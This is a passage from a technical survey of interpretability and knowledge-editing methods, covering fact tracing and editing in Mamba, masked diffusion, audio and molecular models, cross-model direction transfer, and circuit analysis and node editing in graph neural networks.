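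In further experiments, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but made them less varied. The model answered direct questions equally well but did much worse on tasks that relied on the fact without asking about it directly. Rank-one LoRA matrices worked well after ten passes over the documents, so very low rank was not an obstacle in itself. The variety of contexts in training therefore seems to matter more than the rank of the change, although LoRA usually alters many matrices while ROME alters one.

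Models trained on invented documents sometimes brought up the implanted fact when answering questions only distantly related to it, a side effect that standard specificity tests would miss. Mixing web pages into the training data and marking the invented documents with a special prefix reduced this but did not eliminate it.

### Which tests to run

The tests below suit a factual edit to a language model. Each one is there to rule out a particular mistake.

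| Test | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Reworded questions, some with instructions or other text in front | The model has learned the fact, when it has learned one sentence |
| Answers the model writes and ends by itself | The model can give the answer, when the test supplied part of it |
| Other subjects with the same original answer | The edit affected only its own subject |
| Other facts about the edited subject | The edit changed only one thing about that subject |
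| Related questions to which the new answer is wrong | The model understands the fact, when it repeats the new answer everywhere |
| Reversed questions, in yes-or-no form if several answers are right | The model can reach the fact from either end |
| Multi-step questions, with every step scored | The model reasons with the fact, when it guessed or used a shortcut |
| The same questions to the unedited model, with the new fact in the prompt | The edit failed, when the question was too hard for the model anyway |
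| The earliest edits and a general benchmark, repeated every few hundred edits | An editor that works once will work thousands of times |
| Distances between related entities before and after the edit | The model's internal structure is intact because a few sampled answers are |
| Practical tasks that depend on the fact without naming it | The model will use the fact because it can state it |
| Instructions to doubt the fact, and a debate against it | The new fact is as stable as one from ordinary training |

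## Applying the methods to other sequence models

Researchers developed most of these methods on transformers that read text from left to right and predict the next token. When they say that a method or finding "transfers" to another model, they may mean any of four things:

- **The tool transfers** if the procedure runs on the new model and gives usable results. For example, *CircuitKIT* reports running EAP-IG on six families of language model, from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, without tuning it for each family.
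- **The location transfers** if the same relative site matters, such as the early-to-middle layers at the end of the subject's name.
- **The mechanism transfers** if both models reach the answer by the same steps.
- **The artefact transfers** if a direction or edit made in one model works in another.

### A model without attention or MLPs

Mamba is a family of recurrent language models from 2023. Each layer has a single block in place of attention heads and an MLP, and the block adds its output to the residual stream:

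$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $s_i$ carries information from earlier tokens. To compute it, the block applies a matrix $W_a$, a short convolution and a running memory. The gate $g_i$ depends only on the current position, through a matrix $W_g$.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They traced 400 facts by replacing the subject of the prompt instead of adding noise (for example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in a prompt about which sport he played).

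Both models had an early site at the last subject token and a late site at the last token of the prompt. In Mamba, $s$ had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in GPT models. But no part of Mamba matched the MLPs in Pythia, which affect the answer only at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

That left it unclear which matrix to edit. Blocking the whole output of the block weakened the early site more than blocking $s$ or $g$, and restoring the output had a larger effect there than the sum of the effects of restoring $s$ and $g$ separately. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this as evidence that $W_o$ plays a special role. However, the output is $W_o$ applied to the product of $s$ and $g$, so restoring both of them restores the output exactly. The extra effect could come from the multiplication. If an entry is 2 in both vectors in the clean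 run and 1 in both in the corrupted run, restoring either vector raises the product from 1 to 2, while restoring both raises it to 4.

Editing experiments give more direct evidence. ROME can treat any matrix as a store of keys and values, so the researchers tried it on $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ at every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact records. Edits to each matrix worked well over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ gave the best results overall. Edits to $W_a$ generalised poorly in early layers, and edits to $W_g$ suddenly became less effective at some middle layers.

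Attention knockout was harder to adapt because Mamba has no attention scores to block. Its memory is linear, so a researcher can calculate what an earlier token contributes to a later one and subtract it. But the convolution also spreads each token's information over the next three positions, and a nonlinearity then makes that information hard to separate. So even after the subtraction, Mamba could often still use information from the supposedly blocked token.

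Sen Sharma and colleagues instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average, which hides the token from all later positions. On 700 facts, hiding the words outside the subject in early-to-middle layers cut the answer's probability by up to 50%. Hiding the subject lowered it most in the early layers, where the model assembles the name, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject onwards. This resembles Geva and colleagues' account of GPT models, in which information about the relation moves before information about the subject. But the test cannot show that the information goes directly to the last token, because it also hides the information from the tokens in between.

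The researchers speculate that reading left to right produces the early site in any architecture, because the model cannot recognise the subject until it reaches the end of the name. Models that read in both directions offer a way to test this.

### Models that fill in masked tokens

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fills them in over several steps. Every position can attend to every other. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, from June 2026, compares two such models with ordinary language models of similar size. It pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B.

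To trace facts in the diffusion models, the researchers added eight mask tokens after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first one. They used a single forward pass because the usual series of steps would have mixed the layers' contributions. They added noise to the subject exactly as in the ordinary models.

All four models had the usual early and late sites. Dream could have inherited the early site, because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights. But LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so the early site can form without left-to-right reading. This site was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen's.

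When the researchers applied a four-layer MEMIT edit at different depths in each diffusion model, its success correlated much more strongly with the average trace in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) than in Dream (0.33). In Dream, gradient attribution and disabling the MLPs both identified the same layers as tracing, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. The best layers to edit also differed between related models, from 7–10 in Qwen to 4–7 in Dream.

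The location was similar, but the mechanism seems to differ. In a diffusion model, the state at the subject can depend on later words, which it cannot do in a left-to-right model. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that this happens in LLaDA. Attention in the first layer adds information about the wording of the relation to the subject's state, and the MLPs in the next eight layers use the combined state to look up the fact. Restoring the first layer's attention output recovered 24% of the lost probability, and 84% of that effect remained when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation.

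The key for a fact changes with the wording of the question, so an edit fitted to one sentence may not work for another. The researchers averaged keys over many partly masked versions of the statement, including versions that hide the subject instead of the object. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream.

Longer answers caused another problem, which CounterFact largely hides because nearly all its answers are one token long. The June study tested MEMIT on 200 facts at each answer length. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer, in percent:

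| Tokens in new answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

MEMIT searched for its target value with every answer token masked. During generation, however, the model fills in one token and then predicts the rest from a partly completed answer, which the search never included. In one case the new answer was "trance", made up of the tokens "tr" and "ance", but the model wrote "dance".

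The correction reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search. It also runs the search for longer, but the longer search alone raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers to only 39%, compared with 73% for the full correction. The full correction also raised AlphaEdit's success on these answers in LLaDA from 34% to 91%.

### Spoken questions

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong et al., 2026) uses Qwen2-Audio-7B, which can answer spoken questions. An audio encoder converts each frame (a short stretch of sound) into a state, and a language model processes the results.

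Speech has no tokens to mark where the subject's name begins and ends, so the researchers used forced alignment, which matches a transcript to a recording to find the timing of each word. They added noise to the frames containing the subject's name at the bottom of the encoder. A word covers many frames, so they averaged its frames to get the key for an edit.

On 100 CounterFact facts, the strongest effects in the encoder came from layers 25 to 31, and the first word of the subject mattered more than the last. Middle-layer MLPs in the language model also had large effects. Chung and colleagues conclude that both parts of the model encode facts. The encoder result is weak evidence that the encoder stores facts. The noise enters at the bottom of the encoder, so restoring the upper layers gives the language model a clean version of the spoken name, which would help even if the encoder stored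 no facts.

They then made 500 CounterFact edits, resetting the model after each edit to a single layer. Scores are percentages, defined as in the original CounterFact tests:

| Edit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.2 |
| One encoder layer | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| One language-model layer | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| One layer in each | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
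| Fine-tuning in both parts | 98.4 | 73.1 | 49.6 |

Editing both parts worked best overall. An edit to the encoder cannot affect answers to typed questions, which never pass through the encoder, and these scores do not measure that limitation. Such an edit might work by making one spoken name resemble another, so that the language model looks up a different subject.

### Molecules written as text

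Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring. Parentheses mark branches. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a six-layer, left-to-right transformer on SMILES strings.

The model's input is still a sequence of tokens, so probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders needed little adaptation. What changed was the test of success. Instead of checking whether the model recalled a fact, the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and counted how many of the generated strings were valid molecules. They also measured how much attention each head paid to the matching opening digit or parenthesis:

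| Disabled head | Task | Attention to the match | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, head 7 | Rings | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Layer 1, head 2 | Rings | 3.3% | 25.4% |
| Layer 2, head 3 | Branches | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Average of ten random heads | – | – | 90.3% |

For rings, the head that attended most to the opening digit was far less important than one that barely attended to it. The more important head is in an earlier layer, so it cannot use the other head's output for the same token. The researchers suggest that one head tracks open rings while the other drives the prediction, but they do not show how the two are connected.

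A linear probe also recovered a computed variable, the number of further bonds an atom can form, with 99.1% accuracy at layer 3. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream made double and triple bonds more likely and single bonds less likely, but it rarely changed which bond the model chose.

The notation also lets researchers test rewordings that have exactly the same meaning, because one molecule has many valid strings, depending on which atom comes first. In the first layer, the sets of autoencoder features active for two strings of the same molecule overlapped by about 97%. The overlap was lower in deeper layers, so many features there depend on atom order as well as on the molecule. The model had seen only one standard string per molecule in training, which may have made its features more sensitive to order.

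### The same task in different language models

Locations can differ even among ordinary language models. Choe and colleagues found unusually large effects from early attention in Qwen models, and *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) reports that attention's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B peaked in the first five layers. The masked diffusion study also found an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but described it as secondary to that of the MLPs.

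Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared mechanisms in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. One of the tasks was indirect object identification. Xu used attention patterns to find heads like those in the GPT-2 small circuit, then replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

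| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The procedure transferred across the three models, but it found a different circuit in each, with a different group of heads mattering most. Among the twelve combinations of four tasks and three models, no two had the same leading group with an effect of similar size.

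The models' mechanisms may be more alike than the table suggests, because backup heads can hide the effect of disabling one group. In Pythia, disabling the heads that attend to the correct name slightly improved accuracy, but disabling both these heads and the ones that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 53 points. Pythia therefore has both an early route and a late one similar to GPT-2's. The measured effect also depends on the metric. In OLMoE, disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name hardly changed accuracy but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

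Xu also reports that GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%. The mismatch is unexplained, but the prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way, so Xu's results do not straightforwardly extend the original study.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports more agreement on modular arithmetic, where circuits were 52–82% similar in structure across the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions, while circuits made of neurons are more specific to their task. Two circuits may therefore share components that the model needs for almost everything.

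### Moving a direction from one model to another

A direction from one model has no meaning in another until a researcher relates the two models' activation spaces. Sparse autoencoders do not solve this problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that each model gets its own dictionary and that nothing indicates which features correspond.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral texts through two models, A and B, and fitted a linear map between their states:

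$$h_B \approx M_{A \to B}\, h_A + b.$$

A steering direction $\delta$ is a change in the state, so the map carries it forward as $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ instead assigns a score to a state. For it to give the same score in model B, the researcher has to express A's state in terms of B's:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (M_{B \to A}\, h_B + b') = (M_{B \to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

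For example, suppose B's states are the same as A's except that the first coordinate is twice as large. The steering direction $(1, 1)$ becomes $(2, 1)$, while the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$. The probe gives the state $(3, 4)$ a score of 7 in A, and the converted probe gives the corresponding state $(6, 4)$ the same score in B. Converting the probe like a steering direction, to $(2, 1)$, would give 16.

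Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The difference is less clear than these ranges suggest. The probes were already close to perfect, which compresses their scores. On a scale that corrects for this, they kept 65–79% and outperformed steering in nine comparisons. Under the thresholds set in advance, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive. The maps also fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral texts, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than a real difference between the models.

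Other researchers have moved directions between models of different sizes. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports using vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to steer the 8B version. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes mapping autoencoder features from a smaller model to Gemma 2 9B and using them to make it write in capital letters, mention dogs or switch to French. Mapping the features worked better than mapping the smaller model's states directly.

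*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers fit a rotation between the models' vectors for one set of words, then use it to steer towards words outside that set. Success on the new words would be evidence that the models arrange concepts similarly, because it could not come from memorising the fitted pairs.

A ROME edit would be harder to move than any of these directions. A map between residual streams could translate the edit's value, which the MLP adds to the stream. But the key is a pattern of activations inside the MLP, so the researcher would need another map for it or have to recompute it in the new model.

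## Applying the methods to graph transformers and graph neural networks

Most of the tools described so far also work on models that take graphs as input, but averaging results across inputs is less convenient with graphs than with text. A researcher can average a causal trace over a thousand prompts because "the last token of the subject" means the same thing in each. The nodes of a graph have no inherent order, so renumbering them leaves the graph unchanged and only renumbers the model's outputs to match. Node 3 in one molecule therefore doesn't correspond to node 3 in another, and a researcher has to average by role instead, for example over all nodes two steps from a source.

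The network also applies the same weights at every node, so each neuron has one activation per node. Any score for a neuron or a connection has to combine these activations.

### Keeping two runs aligned

Activation patching needs two runs whose states correspond. The easiest way to get them is to keep the graph's nodes and edges and change only the numbers attached to them. In the earlier graph, edge A–B has length 2, B–C has length 3 and A–C has length 7. With A as the source, lengthening A–B to 6 in the corrupted run changes the shortest distance to C from 5 to 7.

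Suppose a two-layer network performs one Bellman–Ford step per layer. After the first layer, its state at B encodes a distance of 2 in the clean run and 6 in the corrupted run. Copying the clean state into the corrupted run gives C a distance of min(7, 2 + 3) = 5, which shows that the answer at C depends on the value held at B. If the corrupted graph had lacked the edge B–C, the copied state could not have reached C, so the patch would have changed nothing there.

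What a patch can reveal also depends on how the model receives the edges:

| Attention | Where the edges enter | Consequence for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Masked to neighbours | A mask on the attention scores | Information moves at most one edge per layer |
| Biased by distance | A bonus added to the scores | Any node can influence any other directly, but near ones have an advantage |
| Unrestricted | Nowhere in the attention | Edges matter only if the node features encode them |
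| Over node and edge tokens | Identifiers in the tokens | Each edge has a state of its own, which a researcher can patch |

In the distance-biased models that El and colleagues trained, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of steps between two nodes. This multiplies a direct neighbour's exponentiated score by 2.72 and that of a node two steps away by 1.65. In the chain 1–2–3, suppose node 1's exponentiated scores are 2 for node 2 and 5 for node 3. Without the bonus, node 3 gets 2.5 times as much attention as node 2. With the bonus, the ratio falls to 8.24 to 5.44, or about 1.5, so a strong match can still outweigh distance, which is impossible with a mask.

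### A ten-edge circuit for shortest paths

MINAR, the toolbox that He and colleagues built for graph neural networks, computes an attribution-patching score for every connection between two neurons at every node, and averages. If $s_v(i,j)$ is the score of the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ at node $v$, the final score is

$$S(i,j) = \left|\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|V_G|} \sum_{v \in V_G} s_v(i,j) \right|,$$

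where $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of test graphs and $V_G$ the nodes of graph $G$. The sign disappears only after the averaging, so opposite scores at different nodes can cancel, as Haklay and colleagues found across token positions in language models.

MINAR then takes the highest-scoring connection not yet in the circuit and adds the best-scoring complete path from input to output that passes through it. It repeats this until the circuit is large enough. Because it adds only complete paths, the resulting circuit can always run on its own. Keeping just the top-scoring connections can leave some that are not part of any complete path.

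The main test used the two-layer Bellman–Ford network introduced earlier. He and colleagues trained it on a few graphs of up to six nodes and tested it on 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes. The input gives the source node the value 0 and every other node 1,000. For the corrupted input, they swapped these two values and set every edge length to zero.

MINAR found a circuit of ten connections among the model's 18,240. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full model's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the loss to about 21,870, which shows that the network stopped working. The exact size of that figure means little, because the loss at a node is $|1 - y/\hat{y}|$, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat{y}$ the prediction, so it grows without limit as the prediction approaches zero.

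This is a stronger check than researchers usually have in a language model, where nobody knows the right circuit in advance. An earlier theoretical analysis had predicted that ten weights would be enough. Four more networks with different random starts learned circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

The result is weaker evidence for attribution patching as a method, because ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. Training had penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero, so it had already largely isolated the circuit.

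The penalty acted slowly. The full network generalised to the large test graphs after about 1,000 passes over the training data, but the smallest working circuit that MINAR found at that point still had 73 connections. That number fell to 31 after 2,000 passes and to ten by 3,000. Stopping training as soon as the test loss looked good would have left a network that was much harder to interpret.

In a variant of the experiment, the researchers could read an algorithmic step directly from the weights. They removed the links from each node to itself, so taking the minimum over neighbours no longer included the node's own distance. The network had to make that comparison some other way, and its 17-connection circuit did so with

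$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}}),$$

where $x_{\text{nbr}}$ is the best distance through a neighbour, $x_{\text{self}}$ is the node's current distance, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the neighbour offers 7 and the node already has 5, the result is 7 − 2 = 5. If the neighbour offers 3, the ReLU term is zero and the result is 3. The learned weights match this formula only approximately.

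In the network that also predicted reachability, described at the start, a circuit of 11 connections classified 98.3% of nodes correctly by itself. Without it, the network's accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as calling every node reachable. The full network judges reachability by its internal distance, so it would call a reachable node unreachable if the path to it were long enough. It still scored perfectly on the test, evidently because the test graphs contained no such case.

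### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues also tried MINAR on a larger network that one would expect to be messier. The network learned seven graph algorithms at once, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and two shortest-path methods, using a shared core of 99,712 connections. On graphs larger than those in training, its accuracy ranged from 36% for depth-first search to 98% for breadth-first search.

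The gradient of the loss with respect to a connection's weight is a much simpler score than attribution patching, and here it often did as well or better. It works between two neurons because a single weight connects them, whereas an edge between two heads in a language model involves many weights and so has no single gradient. In the earlier experiment, however, this score was the only one that missed the ten-connection circuit, needing twelve connections instead, so the two experiments don't establish which score is better. Both take little enough compute to run side by side.

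Circuits for related algorithms overlapped. The circuits for the three algorithms that use edge lengths shared many connections. So did the circuits for depth-first search and for two tasks that textbooks solve with it, finding the nodes and finding the edges whose removal would disconnect the graph.

The corrupted inputs suit those two tasks poorly. He and colleagues set every input feature to zero but kept the edges, and both answers depend only on the edges, so the corrupted graph still contains everything needed to answer. It lacks the number that tells each node its position in the input, so the scores may mostly reflect how the network uses those numbers. He and colleagues suggest changing the graph structure itself for such tasks.

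One way to do that without changing much else is to swap the ends of two edges. For example, given two separate triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, replacing the edges A–B and D–E with A–D and B–E produces a single ring of six nodes. The nodes, the number of edges and each node's number of neighbours stay the same, but a path now connects A to D. Each node's state in one graph can still be matched to its state in the other, but messages along the two removed edges and the two added edges have no counterpart.

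### Circuits over node and edge tokens

If edges are tokens, a researcher can change an edge's endpoints without changing the number of tokens, much as one swaps a name in a sentence. *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* (2026), by Shin, Jeong and Han, applies activation patching and linear probes to a T5 encoder, an architecture designed for text, which here receives a graph as a sequence of node and edge tokens. The researchers studied how the model counts a node's neighbours (its degree), decides whether a node lies on a ring, and finds the shortest-path distance between nodes.

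In all three tasks, features resembling node degree appear in the early layers. The model uses these features directly to count neighbours. For shortest paths, patching results suggest that the early information about local structure feeds a single attention head that copies which nodes are adjacent, and that later layers refine a representation resembling distance.

To determine ring membership, the model gathers evidence that a node is *not* on a ring, such as its having only one neighbour, rather than detecting cycles. This resembles the reachability shortcut, since in both cases the network relies on something easier to compute. A chain linking two rings would be a useful test. The nodes between the rings each have at least two neighbours but are not on a ring, so a model that relies on local evidence might get them wrong.

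These circuits come from one small family of tasks with exact answers. They show that patching can separate the stages of a computation on a graph, but when a model predicts whether a molecule is toxic, there is no known algorithm to check the stages against.

### Attention weights as a map

It is tempting to skip patching altogether, because attention weights in a graph transformer already look like a graph. El and colleagues turn them into one. They average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer, then multiply the results for successive layers:

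$$A_{\text{total}} = A_2 A_1.$$

The product includes indirect attention. Suppose that in the first layer, node 2 places 0.4 of its attention on node 3, and node 1 places none there. In the second layer, node 1 splits its attention equally between node 2 and itself. Node 1's total attention to node 3 is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, even though it never attends to node 3 directly.

They applied this to seven datasets in which the model classifies every node, such as each paper in a citation network. They kept only the strong entries of the product and compared them with the edges of the input graph using the F1 score, which is 100% if the entries match the edges exactly and 0% if none match. Models with unrestricted attention always scored below 4%, while distance-biased models scored between 28% and 86%.

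The models' designs help explain the contrast. In El and colleagues' definition, the unrestricted model's attention receives no information about the edges, so it could infer them only from similarities between node features. The biased model's attention favours neighbours by design. The result shows that a model can classify nodes without reconstructing the graph, but it does not show that a graph transformer ignores edges it has received.

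In unrestricted models, nearly all nodes attended to the same few "reference nodes", while in biased models many nodes attended mainly to themselves. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on graphs where neighbours usually belong to different classes. El and colleagues infer that the models use different algorithms, with the unrestricted models perhaps comparing each node with the reference nodes and the biased models perhaps relying on each node's own features. They did not test this by intervening on the reference nodes.

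The method also leaves out much of what a transformer does. El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the matrices ignores the nonlinear steps between layers and that averaging may blur differences between heads. Their models had at most two layers and two heads. The product omits the residual stream, through which a node keeps its own state without attending to itself. A large attention weight also has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

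Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, tested whether prominent attention goes with importance. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured the change in loss on a single graph:

$$\delta = \text{loss without the head} - \text{loss with it}.$$

They then compared $\delta$ with how widely the head spread its attention. In their own graph transformer, on a peptide dataset, the median rank correlation across graphs was only 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The correlation was close to 1 on some graphs and close to −1 on others, so a head with sharply focused attention might be essential for some peptides and useless for others.

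They illustrate this with a 209-node graph, which they chose because it shows the mismatch. In GPS, a model that runs message passing alongside attention, the most important head ($\delta$ = 0.317) focused mainly on one node, while a head with broad and visually striking attention mattered less (0.113). In a standard graph transformer, the broad head mattered more (0.262) than a focused one (0.188), although both clearly mattered.

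The correlation covers one model and one dataset, and removing heads one at a time can miss important ones that have backups. For one 17-atom molecule, removing any single head from the version of GPS with full attention changed the loss by at most about five billionths, compared with up to 0.016 in Chakraborty and Minary's model. This may be because the message-passing route produced the answer, the heads compensated for one another, or the model was so confident that its loss could hardly change, and an attention map cannot show which.

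Chakraborty and Minary test only heads in this way. They identify important nodes by listing those that receive the most attention from the important heads, although their own result gives reason to doubt this kind of evidence. Patching the states of those nodes would test their importance directly.

### Several motifs along one direction

Steering and probing assume that a concept has a direction more or less to itself. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) show that this assumption can fail in graph networks even with enough dimensions to separate the concepts. They trained three-layer networks to recognise two combinations of rings, a triangle with a hexagon and a square with a pentagon. Each node's only input was its number of neighbours. The networks had 16 dimensions for four ring sizes, so each size could have had a direction at right angles to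 the others.

It usually did not. Pertl and colleagues trained a probe for each ring size and compared the probes' directions across 250 random starts. The table shows how often at least one pair of directions was nearly parallel (absolute cosine above 0.9). GCN, GIN and GAT are common message-passing networks, and pooling combines all the node states into one state for the whole graph.

| Network | Pooling | Node states | Pooled state |
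|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| GAT | Mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | Mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |

The pairs were most often triangles with squares, or pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues trace this to message passing itself. If one ignores the nonlinearities, the node states after $L$ layers are approximately

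$$H^{(L)} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde{A}^k X\, \Theta_k,$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised matrix of connections and $\Theta_k$ holds learned weights. The power $\tilde{A}^k$ represents walks of $k$ steps. A network that recognises triangles and one that recognises squares draw on many of the same short walks, so their detectors come out similar.

Suppose the triangle and square directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Adding 1 unit of "triangle" to a node's state then also adds 0.9 units of "square". A researcher who steers the node states would change both concepts and might attribute the effect to the wrong one.

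Some of the overlap may come from weak probes. Pertl and colleagues counted a ring size as represented if its probe scored at least 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Two weak probes may point in the same direction because the states barely distinguish the two ring sizes, not because two clearly represented concepts share a direction.

The simplest remedy is to intervene after pooling, where the directions overlapped much less often. Using max pooling instead of mean pooling also reduced overlap in the node states of all three networks, but the effect was small for GAT and GIN, and overlap in their pooled states rose. Mean pooling lets one dimension carry the sum of two motifs' signals, whereas max pooling keeps only the stronger signal, which pushes the network to separate them.

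Extra width reduces overlap less steadily. In a second task with 16 concepts, overlap fell as the researchers widened the last layer, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. Some networks never used all the available dimensions, partly because a final ReLU can set a dimension to zero for every graph. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets small negative values through greatly reduced the number of these dead dimensions.

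### Correcting one node

Corrections to a graph network can spread too easily to other nodes, whereas in a language model it is often hard to get an edited fact to carry over to other questions. In *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took nodes that a trained network had misclassified and trained the network on one of them by gradient descent until its label was right, which always worked. The table shows accuracy on the test nodes before and after such an edit, averaged over 50 edits. The MLP is an ordinary network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores the edges.

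| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.4 → 84.4 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 71.8 → 68.3 |
| Flickr | 51.2 → 13.9 | 49.0 → 17.2 | 46.8 → 36.7 |
| Reddit | 95.5 → 75.2 | 96.6 → 55.9 | 72.4 → 69.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.2 → 23.7 | 68.4 → 19.1 | 52.7 → 45.2 |

Editing GraphSAGE to correct its classification of one paper in ogbn-arxiv, a citation network, lowered its accuracy by 49 percentage points. On two datasets, the MLP was less accurate than the two graph networks before the edit but more accurate than both afterward.

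Liu and colleagues blame message passing, which spreads the effect of an edit through the graph. Shared weights cannot be the whole explanation, since the MLP also uses the same weights for every node. A small example shows what averaging over neighbours adds. Let a linear model give node $i$ the output $w \cdot z_i$. A gradient step that corrects node 1 changes $w$ in the direction of $z_1$, so the share of the change that spills over to node 2 is

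$$\frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{z_1 \cdot z_1}.$$

Suppose the two nodes have features $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. In an MLP, $z$ is the node's features and the spillover is 1/2. If the nodes are neighbours and each averages its own features with the other's, both have $z = (1, 0.5, 0.5)$ and the spillover is 1, so the model can no longer change one without the other. Spillover can also be high between distant nodes, because averaging over many neighbours cancels individual differences and leaves what most nodes have in common. The architecture therefore worsens the problem of overlapping keys from ROME.

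EGNN, a remedy from Liu and colleagues, freezes the graph network and adds the output of a small MLP to its output. They first train the MLP briefly so that it barely changes any prediction, then make all edits in the MLP. Because the MLP takes only a node's own features as input, an edit cannot spread along the graph's edges. With EGNN, the loss of accuracy after one edit fell from 46.5 to 2.7 percentage points for the GCN on ogbn-arxiv, and from 40.7 to 0.05 for GraphSAGE on Reddit.

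EGNN overrides the mistake but leaves its cause in the original weights. It also cannot make a correction that depends on a node's position in the graph. In the shortest-path network, every node except the source has the same input features, so an added MLP would shift all their predicted distances by the same amount. The method suits citation networks, where the words of a paper indicate a lot about its topic.

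**Changing the direction of the update.** Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training*, keep the edit in the graph network but remove the part of each step that would raise the loss on the training nodes. Let $g_t$ be the gradient for the node to be corrected and $g_r$ the gradient for the training nodes, which they store before the edit. The new gradient is

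$$g = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\left(g_t - \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_r \cdot g_t}{\|g_r\|^2}\right) g_r\right),$$

where $\lambda$ limits the size of the update. If $g_t = (1, -1)$, $g_r = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0$, the two conflict, and the formula gives $(1, 0)$. A small step in this direction corrects the node and leaves the training loss unchanged to first order. A stronger version, GRE+, splits the training nodes into a few groups and protects each group separately, so that gains in one cannot hide losses in another.

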